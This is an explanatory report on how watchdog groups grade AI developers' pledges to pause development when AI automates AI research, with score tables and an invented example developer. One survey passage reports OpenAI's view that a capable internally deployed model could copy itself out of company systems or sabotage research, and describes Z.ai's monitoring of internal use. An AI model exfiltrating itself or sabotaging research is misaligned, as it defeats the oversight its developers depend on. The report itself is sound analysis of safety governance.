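# Watchdog ratings of AI developers' pledges to pause when AI automates AI research

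## Which pledges are being rated, and who rates them?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, most of them have published promises about what they will do if a model becomes capable of severe harm. Some of these promises are pause pledges, in which the developer commits to stop developing or deploying a model under stated conditions. Several outside groups, or trackers, regularly assess the promises, and some of these groups give grades. A pause would be most awkward for a developer when AI systems become able to do much of the work of AI research, because those are the systems it has most reason to keep running.

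### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The pledges are in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer lists the capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The three differ in detail but share a plan, which *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) describes. The company tests its models for dangerous capabilities during development and adds safeguards to reduce the risk if it finds any.

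As early as 2023, the UK government's guide *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards were not in place.

A capability threshold is a specified level of model ability that triggers a duty for the developer. For example, an invented developer, Tarn, keeps a set of 40 research tasks, each about a week's work for an experienced engineer. If a model completes at least 20 of them without human help, Tarn must keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) on machines that a hired team of hackers has failed to break into, or stop training until it can. In March the model completes 11 tasks, so training continues. In June it completes 23. The hackers broke in the month before and nobody has fixed the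 flaw they used, so Tarn has to stop training.

The pause in this example is a fallback. It takes effect only if the model crosses the threshold and the safeguard is not ready, so it depends on every earlier step. Tarn can legitimately avoid a pause by repairing its security in time. It can also avoid one by raising the threshold from 20 tasks to 30, by testing the model with poor tools so that it scores 17, or by deciding that the security is good enough after all.

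OpenAI sets two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, among other things, it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against the harm before it releases the model, so a pause would delay the release. At Critical, it must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release, so a pause would stop the research itself.

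Most of these commitments began as voluntary policy, but the law now covers some of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Developers that sign the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act must supply a framework to the AI Office.

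### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, much of the industry promised, on paper, to stop. On the first day of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

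AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, reproduces all eight points of the commitments in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the second point, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Under the fourth, which contains the pledge, a company will continue developing and deploying only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk that low.

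The promise is strong as worded, because it covers development as well as release and has no competitor condition (a clause that makes a safeguard or a pause depend on what rival developers do). But it leaves most of the details to the companies. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where it thinks that appropriate, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The promise includes no penalty for breaking it and doesn't specify who inside the company orders the halt or what would end it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models and said in the same announcement that regulation would have to accompany it.

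The Seoul text also refers to thresholds of risk, but it allows thresholds of capability, which most frameworks use instead. Developers have leaned towards capability because they can test what a model is able to do, while nobody can reliably estimate the chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe. The reader then has to accept that a model below the capability threshold carries a tolerable risk, and a developer can set that threshold in the wrong place while following its framework exactly.

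Every signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to 20. In December 2025, METR counted 12 that had published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the remaining two, IBM and Samsung, as having published something narrower. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, still recommended that Mistral and Z.ai (Zhipu's current name) publish a full framework.

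Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all signed at Seoul and published safety frameworks. The same edition of the Index nevertheless lists all four as having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding the competitor condition that the Seoul text lacks.

### Research automation

Research automation means AI systems doing a large share of the work of developing AI, including writing training code, running and monitoring experiments, and perhaps eventually deciding which experiments are worth running. Different developers call it automated AI R&D, machine learning R&D or AI self-improvement.

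Automated AI research differs from the other dangers on the list, which are mostly harms that somebody might do with a model, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid. Developers list it because of what it could bring about, since writing good training code hurts no one in itself. The first worry is speed. METR describes capabilities, including dangerous ones, growing faster than people's ability to provide oversight and safeguards. In the invented example, Tarn tests its models every three months. If its agents cut the time needed to develop the next model to a few weeks, that model can pass two thresholds between tests, and the if-then rule is triggered too late.

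Google DeepMind also worries that someone could misuse such a model to obtain or spread other powerful models without similar care. Control is another concern, because people who no longer do the research themselves are less able to notice when it goes wrong. The EU's Code of Practice lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI systems under loss of control. Unlike most large developers, Meta sets no separate threshold for automated research, which its framework treats as something that could strengthen a model's other abilities.

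Evidence of how far AI has automated AI research comes mainly from the laboratories' own reports. In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, and its researchers still credited people with most of the core ideas behind its latest models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

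Infobae reports that OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers whether they would rather work with its newest internal model, or with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. All but one chose the newest model. The question closely matches the wording of OpenAI's own High threshold. The result suggests that the threshold is no longer remote, though a poll of 28 people cannot show that the company has crossed it.

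### Why this pause would cost more than a late product

When a developer delays a product, it loses sales of that product for a while, and its engineers move on to the next one. With most dangerous capabilities, it can often avoid even those lost sales, because few customers want the dangerous part. For example, a company can train its model to refuse questions about nerve agents and still sell access to the model's other capabilities.

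This compromise does not work for research automation, because the ability that makes the model dangerous also makes it valuable, and the developer itself is an important user. Refusing outside customers would not reduce the risk. A developer that takes the danger seriously has to restrict its own staff's use of the model, which slows work on every model it is preparing. Suppose Tarn's agents make its research one and a half times as fast. Three months without them would leave Tarn a month behind on everything it has planned, and further behind any rival whose agents kept running and improved. This is presumably a large part of the appeal of competitor conditions.

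OpenAI's report suggests how much a developer might give up by pausing. The company asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These trades were hypothetical, and they were for agents already in use. A pause only on training the next model would let researchers keep those agents, so the developer would lose less. Still, a pledge to give up tools that staff value this highly is a bigger commitment than a pledge to release a chatbot a few months late.

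### The four trackers

Four trackers have examined the frameworks in enough detail to cover pause pledges. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores frameworks against the risk management of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. METR compares extracts from the frameworks without rating them.

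| Tracker | Who runs it | First and latest edition | What it examines | Form of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | November 2024; July 2026 | Text and conduct | Letter grade |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI | 2024; July 2025, followed by the paper of Stelling and colleagues | Text only (in 2024, all public documents) | Percentage (earlier, a mark out of 5) |
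| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | 2024; a website without separate editions | Text and conduct | Percentage |
| Common Elements | METR | August 2024; December 2025 | Text only | None |

Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version in February 2026. METR's latest comparison and the paper by Stelling and colleagues cover version 2.2, so neither assesses Anthropic's current pledge. The July 2026 Index includes evidence up to 3 June 2026 and covers the change.

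Some trackers are more involved than others with the frameworks they assess. METR proposed the idea of such frameworks and, in *Published company policies*, offers support to developers exploring one. SaferAI discloses in its paper that it contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company it also scores. Such involvement is hard to avoid in a small field, and it helps the assessors understand what a framework could contain. It also makes a low mark for the whole industry easier to trust than a high mark for one company.

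### Wording, preparation and conduct

A grade for a pause pledge could measure any of three things. One is whether the pledge is well written. Tarn's pledge is, because a stranger could read it and work out that the company had to stop in June. If Tarn had written instead that it "may consider pausing" when a model "substantially accelerates" research, no reader could have told in June whether it was time to pause.

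Another is whether the company is prepared to carry out the pledge. Somebody at Tarn has to run the 40 tasks on time and report the result to a person with the authority to stop a training run that may have been very expensive. That person needs to know which machines to switch off, who may still use the half-trained model, and what evidence would allow a restart. A company may have worked out all of this or none of it, however precise its published framework is.

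The last question is whether Tarn would stop when a competitor's launch is expected in July and investors are calling. Good wording and thorough preparation make it easier to stop and more embarrassing not to, but Tarn could still rewrite the framework in May.

These questions require different kinds of evidence. Anyone with the document can check the wording. Preparation happens mostly inside the company, so outsiders depend on surveys, audits and what the developer chooses to disclose. Outsiders can observe conduct at a threshold only once a company has reached one. Until then, an assessor has to infer it from how the company has treated smaller promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages may overrate a company with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and underrate one with strong internal practice and few written commitments. They add that outsiders cannot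 tell these cases apart without independent audits.

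## How does the AI Safety Index reach its grades, and what grades has it given?

For each edition of the AI Safety Index, staff at the Future of Life Institute choose the companies and the questions, collect the evidence and summarise it. Outside experts on a panel then read the summaries and give each company a letter grade in each subject. The fourth and latest edition, Summer 2026, appeared in July 2026 and covers nine companies.

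### Choosing the questions and the companies

The edition has 37 indicators, each a single item of evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains, and each company receives one grade per domain.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests of current models for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders |
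| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework, or the lack of one |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for AI that matches or exceeds human ability |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation |

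Staff carried over 35 of the indicators from the December 2025 edition. The two new ones, on serious incidents and military use, are both in Current Harms, so the domains most relevant to pausing, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, kept the same indicators.

Future of Life Institute staff chose the companies after consulting Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026. They also considered which companies were still investing in frontier models, and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral joined the Index in this edition. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment.

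### What the graders read

Most of the evidence is public. Up to 3 June 2026, staff collected companies' policies, research papers, reports on model tests, interviews, testimony to governments and press investigations. For Safety Frameworks, SaferAI supplied the set of indicators and shared the evidence behind its own ratings. For Existential Safety, staff used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, which they extended to the end of May 2026. The panel did all the scoring. Because the Index and SaferAI share some evidence, their agreement about a framework is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments would be.

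The panel received the evidence on 3 June, the day collection closed. It came as grading sheets, about 85 pages of tables that summarise what staff found about each company on each indicator. Beside many entries, staff set out what the EU's Code of Practice and the laws of California, New York and Illinois require. The Future of Life Institute describes this legal material as background and tells reviewers to use their own judgement.

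The sheets also explain Chinese regulation, because Chinese developers publish fewer voluntary promises than American ones. The index gives credit for voluntary commitments, but the institute says it is not obvious whether a company is more likely to follow those or draft laws.

The staff's summaries can influence the reviewers who read them. In the sheet on strategy, the entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all open with the staff's finding that they could see no explicit strategy for keeping very capable AI under control. The published results then quote reviewers as finding "no explicit safety strategy" at the same three companies. In Anthropic's entry, the staff also call the company "arguably" the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, an opinion that has little to do with whether it has a plan. The reviewers know the field well and can disagree with the summary,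 but everyone who grades a domain starts from the same one.

### The company survey

On 20 April 2026, staff emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions about matters that developers rarely publish. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute's press release *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) says that five companies, including xAI, answered for the previous edition. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, so a company that does not answer does worse on that indicator and loses a chance to supply evidence for the others.

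Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing, and only three are about internal deployment, a company's use of its own models. Research automation happens through internal deployment, so the answers to those three questions are the most relevant to a pause.

OpenAI answered that internal use becomes a risk in its own right once models reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. It said such a model could plausibly succeed in copying itself out of the company's systems or sabotaging research if it had a tendency to do so and could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI added that it was speeding up work on tests, safeguards and operating procedures. Anthropic answered more vaguely, describing a "nuanced rigorous approach" in which the safeguards depend on the product, the type of harm and the use.

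Z.ai gave the most concrete account of its safeguards. It reported a formal process for managing the risks of internal deployment, including those from automated AI research, with less strict requirements than it applies to public releases. It logs everything staff type into its models and everything the models produce, keeps the logs for at least 30 days, and analyses the interactions for abnormal activity. It also uses a live monitor that can edit suspicious outputs. Z.ai said it has an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk. The panel gave it an F in Existential Safety.

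These answers all describe how to run a model safely, not when the company would switch it off. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets for Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety cite survey answers on internal safeguards, safety teams and research principles, but none on pausing or emergency response. On pausing, the sheets rely on what the companies have published, so they are much better evidence of how a pledge is worded than of whether anyone has prepared to carry it out.

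### From letters to a score

Seven people graded the 2026 edition. Five are professors who work on AI: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; David Krueger of the University of Montreal; Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison; Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal; and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. The other two are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Trager is the only newcomer since the previous edition. The institute says it chose the panel for its expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

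Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise. They give a company one letter for a whole domain and decide how much each indicator should count. They may also add comments. The institute publishes some of these comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader who sees a C cannot tell whether every reviewer gave a C or some gave a B and others a D.

The Future of Life Institute converts the letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A− 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. Two averages follow:

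- Domain score = the sum of the reviewers' grades for the domain ÷ the number of reviewers who graded it
- Overall score = the sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

Suppose three reviewers grade Tarn, the invented developer, on Safety Frameworks, and give it a B, a C+ and a C. The domain score is (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3, or 2.43. If Tarn averages 2.0 in the other five domains, its overall score is 2.07. If Tarn then severely weakens its framework and all three reviewers give it a D, the domain score drops to 1.0, but the overall score drops only to 1.83. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so a company can do badly on its framework without lowering its overall grade much.

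The last step turns the overall number back into a letter. The published scores fit a rule that gives each company the highest letter whose value it has reached. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B− starts at 2.7, though rounding to the nearest letter would have made it a B−. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute's tables list it as a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but another passage in the institute's report lists the same score as a C+.

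Under this rule, a published F need not mean a score of zero. Mistral received an F in five domains and a D− in the sixth, with an overall score of 0.33. If every F stood for zero, the overall score could not have exceeded 0.17, because a D− covers domain scores below 1.0 and would have been averaged with five zeros. Some reviewers must therefore have given Mistral better than an F in domains where its published grade is F. The six companies with an F in Existential Safety may likewise have different scores in that domain.

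### What the two relevant domains ask

The four indicators in Safety Frameworks cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is responsible. A pause pledge falls mainly under risk analysis. Reviewers look for a stated limit on the risk the company will accept, and for pairs of measurements that put the limit into practice. One measurement shows that a danger is rising, and the other shows whether the safeguards against it work. When the first crosses a set level, the second has to meet a set standard. Tarn's rule has this form, with 20 completed research tasks as the level and a security test as the standard. Reviewers look for such measurements because, according to the grading sheet, companies cannot decide consistently when to halt development without them.

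The indicator on responsibility covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them and what the board oversees. The entries on auditing are typical of the evidence. Anthropic promises a review by an outside party about once a year, limited to whether the company followed its own procedures. OpenAI promises independent audits of its security controls for models at the High threshold. The Future of Life Institute's staff found no mention of an audit for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. All of this comes from the text of the companies' frameworks, so it doesn't show how any promised review turned out.

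The four Existential Safety indicators cover strategy, the monitoring and control of models in internal use, published safety research, and support for outside researchers. The strategy indicator covers three kinds of plan. The first is a technical plan for controlling AI systems and for alignment, which means making them pursue the goals that people intend. The second is a plan for the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In this plan, companies should include "clear criteria for when they would halt development/deployment". The third is a plan for how society would govern such systems after the transition.

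Each grading sheet ends with a scale to keep reviewers consistent. The scale describes grades in absolute terms, so in principle every company could get an A or every company could fail.

| Grade | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Comprehensive framework" with clear thresholds, mitigations and governance | "Comprehensive, evidence-based strategy" with quantitative safeguards and research plans |
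| B | "Robust framework" with defined thresholds and oversight, and minor gaps | "Strong strategy" whose technical approach is likely to prevent catastrophe |
| C | "Basic framework" without clear thresholds or detail on governance | "Basic strategy" with few technical or measurable safeguards |
| D | "Weak framework" with vague mitigations and poorly defined accountability | "Weak strategy" with vague or incomplete plans for alignment and control |
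| F | "No credible framework" | "No credible strategy", with safeguards missing or exposure to catastrophe increased |

Neither scale mentions halting. If a reviewer weighted everything equally, each indicator in Existential Safety would make up one twenty-fourth of a company's overall score. The request for halting criteria is one sentence within one of the six points listed under strategy, so it would account for less than 1% of the total. Reviewers can give it much more weight, and some of their comments on withdrawn pause pledges suggest that they did. But readers cannot tell from a company's grade how much the pledge contributed to it.

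The reviewers also apply the scales loosely. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have published no safety framework, which seems to warrant an F. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− because, according to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. That credit may be reasonable, but it means a company can get a D− in this domain without having published any threshold.

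Differences in the companies' Existential Safety grades seem to come more from their research output than from their plans. The sheets list 46 relevant publications since 2023 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the other four. According to the institute, the three leaders scored above the rest only because of their records in research and in supporting outside researchers. Reviewers found little difference between the companies' strategies. The gap between OpenAI's D+ and Meta's F is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI is better prepared to pause. It mostly reflects work that may make a pause less necessary, or may help a company notice that it needs one.

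### The grades so far

A seven-member panel graded six companies for the first edition, which the institute dates to November 2024. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed. The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes these grades from IEEE Spectrum's coverage, which also quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that the purpose was "not to shame anybody".

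A second edition followed in July 2025 and a third in December 2025. No winter 2026 edition seems to have come out yet. In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects.

The two latest editions are the easiest to compare because they share eight companies and 35 indicators. The December 2025 grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and from the institute's web page for that edition.

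| Company | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety Frameworks, Dec 2025 | Safety Frameworks, July 2026 | Existential Safety, Dec 2025 | Existential Safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F | F |
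| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | D− | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | F | D− | F | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | – | F | – | F |

Existential Safety is the weakest domain in both editions. The best grade was a D in December 2025 and a D+ in July 2026. On the panel's scale, the leading developers have weak strategies with vague or incomplete plans, and the others have no credible strategy.

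The overall scores of the top three companies hardly moved. Anthropic's fell by only 0.01, even though its letter grade changed in all six domains. It dropped from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment and from an A− to a B+ in Information Sharing, and it improved in the other four. The overall grade alone would therefore suggest that little changed at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when it replaced its pause pledge.

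The large falls were among the lower-ranked companies. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 and xAI's by 0.52, which took both from a D to an F. Part of xAI's fall may have happened because it stopped answering the survey, since its Information Sharing grade went from a C to a D in the same edition. That would be a fair penalty for becoming less open, but it would be weak evidence about whether xAI's models had become more dangerous.

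### What the institute says the Index cannot do

The index's main weakness is that the Future of Life Institute cannot independently verify what companies tell it or publish, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. The institute calls this a significant limitation given the stakes.

Companies also decide what to disclose, and the institute concedes that it has trouble distinguishing poor planning from poor communication. For example, outside reviewers cannot check whether Z.ai's answers are accurate. If they are, Z.ai watches its internal models fairly closely and has simply published little about it. If they are not, even an F may be too high.

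The Index does not assess some practices because companies rarely disclose them. The institute gives the example of spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights. Tarn's pledge depends on that kind of security. A reviewer could reasonably give Tarn's framework a good grade without learning of the unrepaired flaw.

The institute acknowledges that it may also undervalue a company's safety culture, such as whether staff feel able to stop a launch, because the Index concentrates on what can be documented. The institute tries to capture some of this with indicators on whistleblowing, which draw on press reports and legal complaints as well as policies. Reviewers found that whistleblowing records at several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, did not match their policies. This is one of the few areas where the Index can compare a written promise with later conduct, because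 former employees and journalists made the conduct public. A company that privately decided not to pause might leave no such evidence.

The institute also accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting experts choose their own weights makes it harder to keep grades consistent between reviewers and between domains. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 may provide some of the missing verification, because it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. The audit reports would give the panel evidence beyond the companies' own statements.

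## How does SaferAI score risk management, and what has it found?

SaferAI's own researchers score each safety framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in older high-risk industries.

### Turning a tolerable risk into a rule

The method starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. A company that states how bad the harm would be but not how likely it may be has not really set a limit.

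Engineers cannot check a training run against a statement like that, so the company has to turn it into the paired measurements that the AI Safety Index also looks for. The first, which SaferAI calls a key risk indicator, shows rising danger and is usually a model's result on a test of ability. The second, a key control indicator, shows whether a safeguard works, such as how often people trick a model into giving forbidden answers.

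Tarn, the invented developer, could derive its rule from the risk it is willing to accept. Suppose it will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that somebody steals its model and causes a catastrophe with it. Its analysts estimate that a model able to complete 20 of the 40 research tasks would give a thief a 5% chance of causing one. The yearly chance of theft then has to stay at or below 2%, because 5% of 2% is 1 in 1,000. Tarn pairs the 20 tasks with a security test that it believes only a system this secure would pass. If a model that completes 30 tasks would give a thief a 20% chance, the limit on theft drops to 0.5% and Tarn needs a harder test.

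The 5% is close to a guess, which is an obvious weakness. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, the post that explains its first ratings, SaferAI replies that companies already make such guesses without writing them down. It describes a conversation its staff often had about one of Anthropic's safety levels. One person says the level is too dangerous because a certain kind of attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% with the planned safeguards and finds it acceptable. They disagree about how much risk to accept, which no test of the model could settle.

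SaferAI points to nuclear power as a precedent. The first estimates of the probability of reactor accidents were poor, but producing them pushed experts to publish their methods, and outside criticism then improved the estimates. This is a good reason to make companies disclose their guesses about risk, but a weaker reason to expect those guesses to be accurate soon. Reactor engineers could at least collect failure records for pumps and valves, and nobody has comparable records for AI that automates research. SaferAI acknowledges that there is little public work to build on, and it chose AI-enabled cyberattacks as the first case for its own estimates.

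### From 65 criteria to one percentage

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which dangers the company tracks, how it looks for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm | The framework justifies leaving out any well-known risk |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The risk tolerance and the paired indicators | The levels that trigger safeguards have numbers attached |
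| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and checks that they keep working | The company specifies how often it will test its models |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, who audits and what the board sees | A committee of the board oversees decisions about risk |

Scorers choose from seven values for each criterion. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the criterion, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial, sparse treatment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 75% for substantial detail. Scores of 90% and 100% are for treatment that looks complete. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. On a few criteria, a company can also earn full marks another way, such as by having outsiders verify a safeguard instead of publishing its own proof.

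The criteria are arranged in nested groups, each with its own weight. A criterion's share of the total score is its weight multiplied by the weights of all the groups it belongs to. For example, the criterion on whether a company quantifies its risk thresholds makes up 45% of the group on key risk indicators. That group is 30% of a larger one on putting the risk tolerance into practice, which is 65% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is 25% of the total.

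- Share of the overall score = 0.45 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0219, or about 2.2%

OpenAI scores 25% on this criterion, the highest of any company. It earns credit for the fivefold speed-up in its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The criterion contributes about 0.55 points to OpenAI's overall score of 33%. If OpenAI put well-chosen numbers on all its thresholds, its overall score would rise by less than two points.

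Very little of the score depends on a pause pledge. A policy of pausing development when safeguards fall short counts for 3.25%, so a company without one could in principle still score almost 97%. The two heaviest criteria, at 5% each, are whether the framework covers the well-known risks and whether it justifies any omissions. A promise not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators counts for less than 0.2%. SaferAI reasonably set these weights according to its own view of what matters for managing risk in general, but this makes the overall score a poor guide to a company's commitment to pause.

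One researcher first scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, and a second scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score, checking the reasons for it and whether the team had treated the companies consistently. The team went over the scores again until little disagreement remained. This process should catch mistakes, but because the reviewers started from a colleague's score, it cannot show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

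SaferAI publishes a reason for every score, with quotations, so a reader who doubts a score of 25% can look up the passage behind it. The reasons and suggested improvements run to over 100,000 words, covering a little over 100 pages of frameworks. The AI Safety Index keeps its reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't check them this way.

### The ratings of 2024 and 2025

*Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported SaferAI's first ratings on 2 October 2024. The scale ran from 0 (no risk management) to 5, and SaferAI called anything above 4 strong. The ratings covered risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. SaferAI left out governance because a well-governed company should also do better in the other areas, so scoring it separately might have counted the same strength twice.

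All the companies scored far below 4, and they did worst on setting a risk tolerance. Chow wrote that Elon Musk's xAI was rated lowest. TIME later gave xAI's score as 0% and Meta's as 14%, which is about 0.7 out of 5. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score, which would put it at roughly 28%.

SaferAI's second round, in July 2025, covered 12 companies and used the 65 criteria and the percentage scale. Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. The Future of Life Institute noted in its newsletter that SaferAI had found weak or very weak risk management at all 12 companies.

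Google DeepMind fell by about eight points, while Meta rose by eight and xAI by 18. These movements are poor evidence of how the companies' safety changed, because SaferAI changed what it measured. In 2024 it assessed everything a company had published, including research papers and reports on individual models, but in 2025 it assessed only the company's framework. It also added governance and made the criteria more detailed, which it told TIME accounted for some of the differences.

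Meta and xAI had each published a framework or a draft of one in February 2025, so SaferAI had a new document to score for each company. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that companies at first "weren't even writing down their plans". Much of the apparent progress probably came from companies writing their plans down. That helps, since outsiders cannot hold a company to a plan they have never seen, but it is a much smaller improvement than a jump from 0% to 18% suggests.

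### What the twelve frameworks contain

The paper by Stelling and colleagues, which first appeared in December 2025, sets out the method in full and scores 12 frameworks. The bottom row of its table combines the best existing practice by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and applying the usual weights.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
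|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
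| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Small gaps in this table, such as the one point between Anthropic and OpenAI, mean little. Anthropic's own score is a point lower than in July 2025, although SaferAI seems to have scored the same version of its policy both times. SaferAI also describes its criteria as an aspiration, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what is necessary for safety.

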